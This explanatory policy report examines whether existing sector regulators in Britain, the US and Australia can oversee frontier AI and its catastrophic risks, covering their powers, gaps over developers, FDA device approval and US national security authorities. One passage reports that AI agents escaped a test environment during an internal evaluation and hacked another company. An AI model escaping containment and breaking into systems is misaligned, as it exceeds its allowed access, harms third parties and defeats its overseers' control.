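# Can existing sector regulators oversee the risks of advanced AI?

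## What does it mean to leave AI to existing regulators?

The sectoral approach is the policy of governing artificial intelligence (AI) through existing regulators, each within its own remit (the activities it is legally responsible for), instead of creating a regulator for AI itself. The United Kingdom adopted this policy in 2023, Australia has settled on a version of it, and the White House recommended it to the US Congress in March 2026. The European Union instead passed a dedicated AI law. It is still unclear whether regulators created to oversee medicines, banks and airlines can also handle the most capable AI systems, including their catastrophic risks. These are risks of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, the failure of critical infrastructure or lasting loss of human control over AI.

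A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is one, and its rules already cover some AI. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that AI with a medical purpose very likely counts as a medical device, so it has to meet the device rules before anyone puts it on the market. A cross-economy regulator enforces one kind of law in every industry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does this for data protection, so hospitals, banks and recruitment agencies all answer to it when they feed people's personal details into an AI tool.

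The two types overlap a good deal. In 2023 the British government illustrated this with a hypothetical insurer that wants to use an algorithm to set its premiums. The insurer has to consider data protection, equality and consumer law, as well as the financial services legislation specific to its industry.

That insurer is a simple case because it designs its own algorithm. Usually several firms are involved. A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one, such as a bank or a hospital. Much of the difficulty with the sectoral approach comes from developers and deployers being separate organisations.

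### The countries that chose it

The British policy dates from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) that ministers presented to Parliament in March of that year. The department gave regulators five principles to apply within their remits:

- safety, security and robustness
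- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful AI decision and have it put right

The principles had no legal force. The department expected to add a statutory duty later, requiring regulators to have "due regard" to them, but would drop that plan if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.

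There would be no new regulator. The department reasoned that existing bodies know their industries best, and that a cross-sector AI regulator "would introduce complexity and confusion" and probably clash with them. This reflected its principle of "Regulating the use – not the technology", under which a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot in a diagnostic clinic. The UK government's announcement of the policy, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, named the health and safety, equality and competition regulators as examples of who would do the work. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have remits relating to AI, but none is dedicated to it.

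The department acknowledged that many AI risks cut across several regulators' remits or fall into the gaps between them, and it planned a central government function to monitor them. The risks it listed for monitoring included existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI biosecurity risks. If a priority risk fell outside every remit, the central function would suggest a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit. So even in the original design, monitoring catastrophic risks was mainly a job for central government.

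Ministers have kept the policy since then, but with growing signs of doubt. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them by then. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that "AI is already regulated in the UK". Ten months later a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

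In October 2026, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, it would depart significantly from the sectoral approach. A dedicated AI law still seems some way off. The government wants international agreement first and plans to seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has also argued that a purely British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

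The American version is blunter. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asks Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", and instead to support "sector-specific AI applications" through existing bodies with subject expertise and through industry-led standards. These are recommendations for legislation and have no legal force of their own.

The White House makes two other recommendations that matter for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It wants Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development at all, arguing that development is inherently an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. It also wants the national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, consult developers, and plan for any concerns, which falls short of regulating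 the models. If Congress adopted the whole package and did nothing else, the states would lose the power to regulate the building of frontier models and no new federal body would gain it. Any control would have to come from powers that federal agencies already hold.

Australia's government explored mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead promised to build on existing law, according to *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In *Australia's AI Plan*, the law firm Mallesons likens the result to the British approach, with each regulator responsible for finding and addressing AI harms in its own domain, and contrasts it with the paths of Europe, South Korea and Japan. The government put A$29.9 million into an AI Safety Institute, which is to give the regulators independent advice, according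 to MLex (2025). By March 2026, the institute was still recruiting and the government had scrapped its own proposal for an expert advisory body, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*.

### Why a general-purpose model is an awkward fit

Regulating by use works well when an AI system has one specific use. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms clearly belongs to the medical regulator. A frontier model has many uses, so it does not belong to any single sector regulator. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the underlying technology, the foundation model, as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. One model might be answering a bank's customers, summarising a patient's notes and writing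 software for an electricity company at the same time.

Suppose the developer updates that model and the new version is more likely to state falsehoods confidently. The financial regulator would see some bad advice to borrowers, and the health regulator would see some faulty summaries. Each could tell the organisations it supervises to stop using the model, but only the developer could fix the model itself. Each regulator would also see only a small part of the evidence, and might reasonably mistake the fault for a local problem.

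The Joint Committee found that the law makes this worse because developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risk or prevent the harm. The committee separately argues for a single new regulator. Bird & Bird observe that foundation models cut across every sector, which matters less if the regulators' main job is to promote AI than if it is to enforce rules.

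The other difficulty is that a regulator of uses steps in only when somebody uses the product, and some dangers arise earlier. In the summer of 2026, as Rough recounts, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The model had no deployer or customer and was not at work in any industry. The same problem arises with internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model inside the company before or without public release. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment among ten gaps in the British framework. The committee also worries about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has released one, it is very hard to control what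 people do with it, so a regulator who waits for the first harmful use will probably act too late.

Even so, there is a serious case for waiting. Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research body, recommended patience in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024). It argued that many AI harms are old harms and that existing law often covers them by accident. For example, European officials had worried about AI that plays inaudible sounds to keep lorry drivers on the road for too long. Australia already limits driving hours, so using AI that way is illegal there. The commission also thought that rules written in advance for general-purpose models would tend either to miss the real harms, because nobody yet knows how the models will be used, or to cost more than they save.

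This is good advice for harms that start small. If a chatbot gives bad shopping advice, regulators can watch, learn and adjust, and the people who lost money can get it back. The commission suggested that negligence and consumer safety law may be enough where harms are "reversible and compensable", and it left artificial general intelligence out of the paper. Mass casualties are neither reversible nor compensable. The disagreement about catastrophic risk is therefore largely about whether smaller, survivable warnings will come first, and whether a regulator could act on them.

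The commission also said that rules should apply to whoever is best placed to control the risk, and accepted that this will sometimes be the developer. It is closer to the critics of the sectoral approach on that point than its conclusions suggest.

### Authority, capacity and the five conditions

When people disagree about whether existing regulators can cope, often some are talking about authority and others about capacity. Authority means a regulator's legal powers, which determine whom it can bind, what it can demand and when it can act. Capacity means everything a regulator needs to do its job: authority, information, expertise, money and independence. Authority is therefore necessary for capacity but not sufficient.

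A regulator can have expertise but lack the authority to act. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a data and technology unit of 80 people and has taken a close interest in partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Bird & Bird report that it opened five merger investigations into these partnerships from December 2023 onwards, and concluded in four of them that it had no jurisdiction to go further. Amazon's deal with Anthropic, for instance, did not meet the legal thresholds for turnover and market share. A regulator can also have ample powers but no staff who can interpret a developer's test results. So when a regulator says its existing powers are adequate, it is describing its legal authority, and most questions about its capacity remain open.

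A regulator can handle a given risk if it meets five conditions.

1. It has power over the actor who can prevent the harm. Road safety law covers drivers, through licences and traffic rules, and it also covers manufacturers, through vehicle standards and recalls. If the brakes are badly designed, no amount of power over drivers will fix them.

2. It has power to act before the harm happens. A company cannot sell a new medicine in Britain until the medicines regulator has licensed it. This is prior approval, a rule that a product may not be sold or used until a regulator has agreed. A power to inspect a product or suspend it early can also meet the condition. A power to fine the company afterwards does not, although the threat of a fine may deter.

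3. It has access to the information it needs, whether or not the company wants to share it. When the ICO audited AI recruitment tools it found some that filtered candidates by protected characteristics and some that had scraped millions of profiles from job sites and social media. It made about 300 recommendations and the companies accepted all of them. But the audits were voluntary, and a company with more to hide could have said no.

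4. It has staff who can judge that information. An aviation regulator that receives a manufacturer's test data on a new wing needs engineers who can tell whether the tests were the right ones. Without them it is taking the manufacturer's word, however many documents it holds.

5. It has the money and independence to act on what its staff conclude. In November 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for failing to check users' ages. It is harder to do this to a company that can outspend the regulator in court, or one whose investment ministers are hoping to attract.

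The conditions apply to one regulator and one risk at a time. The MHRA might meet them for a diagnostic tool but fail the first for the general-purpose model inside it. A regulator needs all five, so strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is probably the clearest example. It does well on the fourth condition, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But it is not a regulator. It sees new models before release because developers choose to cooperate, and if it thinks a model is unsafe, it cannot make the developer act.

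## What powers do regulators say they already have?

British regulators have generally told Parliament that their powers are adequate for AI, but each was speaking about its own remit. The fullest account came on 4 February 2026, when three of them gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The witnesses were William Malcolm of the ICO, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, and Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain.

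### What the British regulators told Parliament

Malcolm was the most confident. The ICO's remit covers any use of personal data, from training a model to running a health app on someone's phone. When that use causes harm, he said, "clearly we have the powers that we need to tackle that". He also expected the Data (Use and Access) Act to give the ICO new powers to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for an outside technical report on its system. These powers would help with the third of the five conditions, access to information.

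Malcolm qualified this by saying that people have a right to have their data deleted, but a model cannot simply delete what it learned from one person, so someone has to decide what kind of filter or block would comply. He also said the law requires organisations to use no more data than they need, but a model trained on too little data can be more biased. He accepted that there were open questions about foundation models, which he said the government was considering.

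The ICO's restriction to personal data is a serious limit. If a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus, the ICO could ask whether the developer had handled people's data lawfully during training, but that would not address the risk of the virus.

Stephenson said that for the EHRC the issue was "less about powers" than about capacity, after years of a frozen budget. If an AI system seems to discriminate, the EHRC can demand the data behind it. Its enforcement powers are weaker under the Human Rights Act, which binds only public bodies, than under the Equality Act, which binds private employers and service providers. She also thought that some parts of public life, such as social security, were much less regulated than healthcare. The tax authority had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63% of cases the claimants had not left permanently.

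Breeze said that Ofcom regulates AI where companies deploy it, within the sectors Parliament has assigned to it. When the chair asked about harms that fall to no regulator, Breeze replied that "nothing immediately springs to mind", but he then mentioned AI chatbots and image generators that do not fit squarely within the online safety rules. He later said Ofcom values its contact with the AI Security Institute because "we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the models themselves. So by its own account, Ofcom does not meet the first condition for a fault that only the developer can fix.

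The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, is a strong law with large gaps. It covers only illegal content and content that is harmful to children on social platforms, search engines and pornography sites. If a foreign state makes a fake video of a politician to interfere in an election, that may be a crime, and platforms have duties to deal with the video, provided that somebody can trace it to its source. If a British prankster makes the same video without breaking any law, Ofcom can do nothing about it on social media, because Parliament deliberately left lawful falsehoods out of the Act, except where they harm children.

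Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI with medicines and asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse approval to a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that the ICO has "no veto as such".

Ofcom had said something similar more than two years earlier. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) records that in October 2023 MPs asked Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, whether it felt equipped to regulate AI. "The short answer is yes", she said, because the laws it enforces are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to a broadcaster or a social network whatever technology it uses.

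The committee's chair, Greg Clark, then asked about deepfakes made by members of the public. Dawes said that Ofcom had no general remit over disinformation, only powers over the broadcasters it licenses and a new duty concerning foreign interference in elections. Clark was surprised that she had not asked for more. She replied that Ofcom could absorb AI within its existing remit, but she was "definitely not saying" that its legislation would cover every new risk. The government would have to legislate for the rest. The British regulators probably all mean only that AI does not stop them from doing their existing jobs.

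They repeated much the same position in writing in 2024, after the government asked a group of regulators to publish their approaches to AI by the end of April. The ICO argued that the government's five AI principles largely matched principles already in data protection law. Ofcom again stressed technology-neutral regulation, and named synthetic media, personalisation, and security and resilience as the main risks across its sectors.

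Some outside experts are more critical. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the same human rights inquiry in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reports. He and the regulators may largely agree on the facts, because a law that applies to AI only when personal data or a licensed broadcaster is involved can fairly be called incidental.

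### The American agencies

The leaders of four American agencies made the equivalent claim in April 2023. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that "Existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" just as they apply to other practices. The agencies were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy.

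The regulators gave examples of their existing powers. A lender cannot excuse itself from the rules on credit decisions by saying that its algorithm is too complex to explain. Software that screens tenants must comply with the Fair Housing Act. The FTC had already made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected, a severe penalty that falls on the developer. It had also warned that a company might break the law by deploying AI before taking steps to assess and reduce the risks. That warning is the broadest claim in the document because it does not specify a particular kind of harm.

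The joint statement's current status is unclear. It never had legal force, so there was little to repeal, and the laws it was based on remain. But the agencies have taken down much of the guidance that supported it. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of documents, including the circular on complex credit algorithms that the statement relied on, though the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* does not list the joint statement itself. The EEOC removed its AI pages, including joint statements, in January 2025. They were still missing in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026), although the EEOC's formal enforcement plan continued to list AI as a priority.

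Changes in enforcement probably matter more than missing web pages. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close every pending complaint that relied solely on "disparate impact", according to an Associated Press report carried in 2LT's *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias* (2025). Disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral rule hurts one group more than others without a good business reason. AI discrimination often takes this form because employers who buy screening tools rarely intend to discriminate.

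Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* describes a rough test from the EEOC's old guidance. An employer might have a problem if one group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool accepts 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the ratio is 70%. A woman whom the tool rejected can still sue, but without the EEOC's investigators or its power to demand documents.

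The FTC has also changed how it applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 the commission used it to impose an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, having decided that its own complaint did not meet the Act's requirements. Christopher Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Any regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have to act because of how they could be used, before anyone had used them.

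In July 2026 the commission proposed a new use for Section 5. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company would probably be deceiving its customers if it steered an AI system's answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that a company could comply by telling customers clearly and repeatedly what it had done. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example. Another law firm, Spencer Fane (2026), notes that ordinary AI mistakes would not count as deception, and that companies could still block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks. However, the policy would not require developers to guard against misuse.

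The FTC's proposal has critics on different sides of technology policy. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that government should not be an arbiter of truth. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, usually favours relying on existing law. Its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) shares the commission's concern about a patchwork of state laws but opposes using Section 5 to police the output of AI systems.

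This dispute complicates the view that general laws are enough. Such laws cover new technology only when an agency reads them broadly, and a broad reading can be challenged or abandoned by the next set of commissioners. The FTC warned companies about AI with discriminatory effects in 2023 and about undisclosed efforts to correct for such effects in 2026, relying on the same statutory words both times.

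### The case for relying on existing powers

There is still a good case for the sectoral approach, first because regulators can act quickly under existing law. The CFPB didn't need a new AI law to tell lenders that using an opaque algorithm did not excuse them from complying with the law. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data protection principles had likewise survived earlier waves of technology. A statute written around the chatbots of 2023 would already look dated.

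Some evidence also supports the British white paper's point that existing regulators know their industries. The ICO has run a "sandbox" for five years, in which it advises companies while they are still developing a product. In 2025, Ofcom had to persuade pornography sites to check their users' ages. Breeze reported that services had introduced the checks, though many people had doubted that the sites would comply. A new AI regulator would have to build this kind of knowledge and influence from scratch, probably by hiring staff from existing regulators.

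The white paper also rests on a more fundamental argument, that the harm AI causes depends on how it is used. Breeze asked whether AI is more like a pharmaceutical or more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments regulate mainly through its effects in particular sectors. If it is like electricity, a regulator for AI itself makes little sense.

Adam Thierer of R Street has argued several times that existing US law can already deal with AI harms. *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, which he gave to Congress in May 2025, lists consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls, liability for defective products and the common law, and cites the 2023 joint statement in support. He wants governments to police harmful uses after the fact instead of requiring audits and impact assessments in advance. His main worry is that small companies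 would have to follow dozens of conflicting state laws before they had hurt anyone. He has a point about cost, because a large developer can afford a compliance department and a start-up usually can't.

Thierer made this argument in the same month that the CFPB withdrew its circular on credit algorithms. The underlying law survived, so the withdrawal does not refute his argument, but the argument depends on somebody enforcing the law.

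Technology-neutral law is also less common than the British evidence suggests. Researchers at ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, want fewer barriers to AI. They point out that federal rules on pilots and vehicle controls are written for human operators, and that the approval process for medical devices is designed for products that stay the same. Data protection and equality law adapt easily because they consist of broad principles, which regulators mostly apply without approving products first. Aviation and medical regulators can keep a product off the market, but they do so through detailed rules for particular kinds of product. A regulator with the power to block an AI system in advance may therefore need to rewrite its rules first.

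### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done some of this rewriting, and its record is the best evidence that an existing regulator can handle AI. Its list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs, and the FDA says the list is incomplete. Another IntuitionLabs article reports that the agency cleared six such devices in 2015 and 295 in 2025. To be listed, a device must meet the agency's requirements before sale, including a focused review of safety and effectiveness, as the FDA explains in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation, argues that the FDA model depends on this power to keep products off the market.

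AI strained the FDA's review system because manufacturers want to keep improving their software after selling it, and reviewing every update would be slow. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, described in its final guidance of August 2025. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

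For software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans, for example, the plan might let the company retrain it on images from newer scanners, provided that each new version catches at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Extending the software to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

This experience is limited mostly to software that reads images, since radiology accounted for 76% of the devices authorised up to the end of 2025. Of the 1,247 devices then on the list, 96% had arrived through 510(k) clearance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. This route mainly requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a lower bar than proving from scratch that it works. An audit of 691 devices, described by IntuitionLabs, found incomplete reporting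 of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes.

The FDA has little experience with the kind of AI that most worries people. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that no authorised device uses generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to confirm because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* does not yet identify devices with language-model functions, though the agency plans to. But the claim seems broadly right, and the trade publication MedTech Dive describes generative AI and foundation models as a challenge for regulators.

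The FDA's change plans show that a regulator can require prior approval and still allow rapid software updates. The plans work for a stroke detector because the manufacturer has said what the device is for, so everybody can agree on what a good test looks like. A frontier model has no defined set of uses, and its developer may not know what a new version can do until after training it. The FDA has not shown how to approve a product with such an open-ended purpose.

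### Which harms the claims cover

Taken together, the claims of adequate authority concern a fairly narrow set of harms.

| Who made the claim | Powers it rests on | Main harms in view |
|---|---|---|
| ICO, February 2026 | Data protection law | Misuse of personal data, opaque or unfair automated decisions |
| EHRC, February 2026 | Equality and human rights law | Discrimination, breaches of rights by public bodies |
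| Ofcom, October 2023 and February 2026 | Broadcasting, telecoms and online safety law | Illegal content, content harmful to children, election interference |
| Chopra and colleagues, April 2023 | Civil rights, consumer and competition law | Bias in lending, housing and jobs, deceptive claims about AI |
| Thierer, May 2025 | Existing law in general | Fraud, discrimination, defective products |
| FTC, July 2026 | Ban on deceptive practices | Undisclosed ideological steering |
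| FDA, continuing | Device authorisation | Unsafe or ineffective medical devices |

None of these claims is about mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI. Ofcom's telecoms remit relates to critical infrastructure, but the officials' evidence was mainly about what people see online. The FTC's 2023 warning about releasing AI without assessing the risks might cover catastrophic risks, but the commission's reasoning in the Rytr case makes that look unlikely under its current leadership.

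This silence is partly due to the choice of witnesses. The Joint Committee was studying human rights, so it invited regulators of privacy, equality and online content. The bodies that oversee nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens and electricity grids did not testify, and they may have relevant powers. But ministers cannot use this testimony as evidence that existing regulators can deal with catastrophic risk, because the witnesses did not claim that they can.

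Four months after defending existing law, Thierer treated frontier models as a separate problem in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025). He argued that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should handle the models' safety and security. He added that Congress could give them more authority and money to do this.

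## Do those powers reach the companies that build advanced AI?

In Britain, regulators' powers mostly do not reach the companies that build advanced AI, at least until somebody puts a model to use. The US federal government has powers that can reach a developer directly, and in June 2026 it used one of them to force two of the world's most capable models off the market. That was a national security power, though, and it is doubtful that the law allows this use of it.

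A hypothetical example shows where the various powers start and stop. An American company with an office in London trains a frontier model, lets its own engineers use it for a few weeks and then sells access to it. A bank uses the model to answer customers' questions, and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes. A man with a grudge against his water company asks the model how to break into the company's control systems.

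### Training and internal use

The ICO is the British body with the clearest power over a company while it is training a model. It can demand information about any personal data in the training set and order the company to stop using that data, but its remit doesn't cover other aspects of training.

In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden told the US Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day back in office, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier models. But according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,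 no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

California law requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office has no power to halt that use.

Britain has nothing similar. The closest is probably general health and safety law, which requires employers to protect the public from the dangers of their work and lets inspectors halt an activity that risks serious injury. In principle, this might cover a London laboratory running a dangerous model. But Parliament passed the law in 1974 with factories and building sites in mind, and it would not help with a model running on computers in Texas. This gap matters in practice because the containment failures of 2026 happened during tests that the developers ran themselves.

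### Release

British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a system they think poses unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026). The committee found that the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when a system is deployed. This leaves responsibility with the people who use it instead of the people who designed it.

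The committee also noted that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power. If its testers found that the model would give the man a working plan for attacking the water company, they could not delay the release.

The committee's finding is right about general-purpose models, which a company can sell in Britain without anyone's approval. It is slightly too broad, because medical device law already keeps some AI products off the market until they meet its requirements. Besides a single regulator, the committee wants Parliament to require prior approval for high-risk systems. The government's long-promised bill would have been narrower. A witness told the committee in October 2025 that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

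American regulators are formally in much the same position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with the developers' consent. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for this kind of testing. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to be covered.

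The order also states that it is not intended to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the Commerce Department stopped two new models ten days later.

### The bank, the hospital and the water company

Once the bank starts using the model, regulators have plenty of power, but nearly all of it is over the bank. British financial regulators can demand the bank's records, order an outside review of its systems and restrict its business. They can supervise the developer only if the Treasury designates it as a critical supplier to the financial system. American bank regulators can examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. No bank regulator in either country could tell the developer to withdraw the model from everybody else.

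The hospital's case depends on what the developer says the product is for. If a company sells the note-summarising tool for a medical purpose, the MHRA in Britain or the FDA in the United States can treat it as a medical device, demand evidence about it and take it off the market. If a doctor pastes the notes into a general-purpose chatbot, there may be no medical device to regulate. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, could still tell the hospital to stop, and the US government could threaten the hospital's Medicare funding, which few American hospitals can survive without. Neither could make the developer fix the model.

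The man with the grudge is the hardest case because no regulator supervises him. If he breaks into the control systems he commits a crime in both countries, and under Trump's June order the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. But a prosecution normally comes after the attack. Only the developer is well placed to stop him beforehand. It could train the model to refuse requests like his, or watch for them and close his account. No British regulator can require it to take either step to protect the water supply.

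### Chatbots and the Grok investigation

Whether a regulator's powers cover a company sometimes depends on how the company offers its model. The Online Safety Act may not cover a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time, because such a chatbot may not count as a social platform, a search engine or a pornography site. That is why Ofcom's witness, Breeze, mentioned chatbots and image generators when the Joint Committee asked him about gaps.

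He was speaking during a scandal about this issue. In January 2026 Ofcom had opened an investigation into the social network X, after people used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. X clearly falls within the Act because its users share posts with each other. But Grok's developer, xAI, also offered it as a separate app, where someone could make the same picture and save it to a phone without sharing anything on the service. Ofcom's investigation did not cover people making images in the separate app.

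The ICO, the privacy regulator, opened its own investigation in February, and it could include xAI, the developer, because a picture of a real person is personal data. The online safety regulator could not pursue xAI, although it was worried about the same pictures. The ICO's involvement was lucky, because data protection law would have been much less useful if the pictures had shown invented people.

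Ministers could use their new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring more chatbots under Ofcom's supervision, but they had not done so by October. Even if they do, the regulations may not help much with catastrophic risk, because a clear explanation of how a water company's control systems work is usually legal and might be all the man needs.

### What American law offers

The US government has more powers it could use, mainly because Congress has given presidents broad authority over national security and trade. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, surveyed these powers in 2024 in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It found that the government would need a new law to track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models, but that several existing statutes could cover part of this.

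| Power | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from companies, putting government orders first and, in theory, allocating scarce materials | Presidents have used it to increase production, and have not allocated materials since the Cold War |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or release it to foreigners | Published software is generally exempt |
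| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Investigating or banning dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | The threat must come at least largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing certain electronic devices in a war or emergency | Courts might not accept that it covers data centres |
| Conditions on federal money | Requiring safety measures from contractors | A company can turn down the money |
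| FTC Act | Demanding information for industry studies, and acting against unfair or deceptive practices | It is a consumer protection law and fits weapons risks badly |

Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president obtain information for national defence. The Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces, and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Biden's order went further because it required reports indefinitely rather than once. Some Republicans and industry groups called this illegal, but LawAI thought their public arguments were weak.

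A president could in theory use the same Act much more aggressively. LawAI described a scheme in which the government would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order other companies to prioritize other work over dangerous models, but thought this unlikely. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration never used the power to allocate materials. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and when LawAI wrote, it was due to expire in September 2025.

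Export controls are quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, at least to some countries. It can also require a licence for a particular export without waiting for a new rule, by sending one company an "is informed" letter. It sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022, and the new restriction on sales to China and Russia took effect immediately. LawAI correctly rated new uses of export controls on AI as likely in the near future.

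The exemption for published software leaves a large gap in export controls. They generally could not stop our developer from posting the model's weights (its trained parameters) on the internet. The exemption exists partly because of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that had prevented people from publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, because weights control what a computer does and humans can't read them, but the law is unsettled.

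The FTC Act is the only one of these powers that already applies to selling an unsafe product to Americans. The commission can act against "likely" harm before it happens, and against companies that give others the means to deceive consumers. LawAI suggests that the commission could sue a developer for releasing a model carelessly, then settle on terms that include security measures and outside audits. If it did this often enough, the settlements would start to look like licensing. This approach was always a stopgap, and the commission's decision to set aside its order against Rytr makes it even less likely.

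### The Supreme Court and old statutes

An agency that wants to use an old law in a new way also has to persuade the courts. Under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, judges used to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute so long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can consider the agency's opinion.

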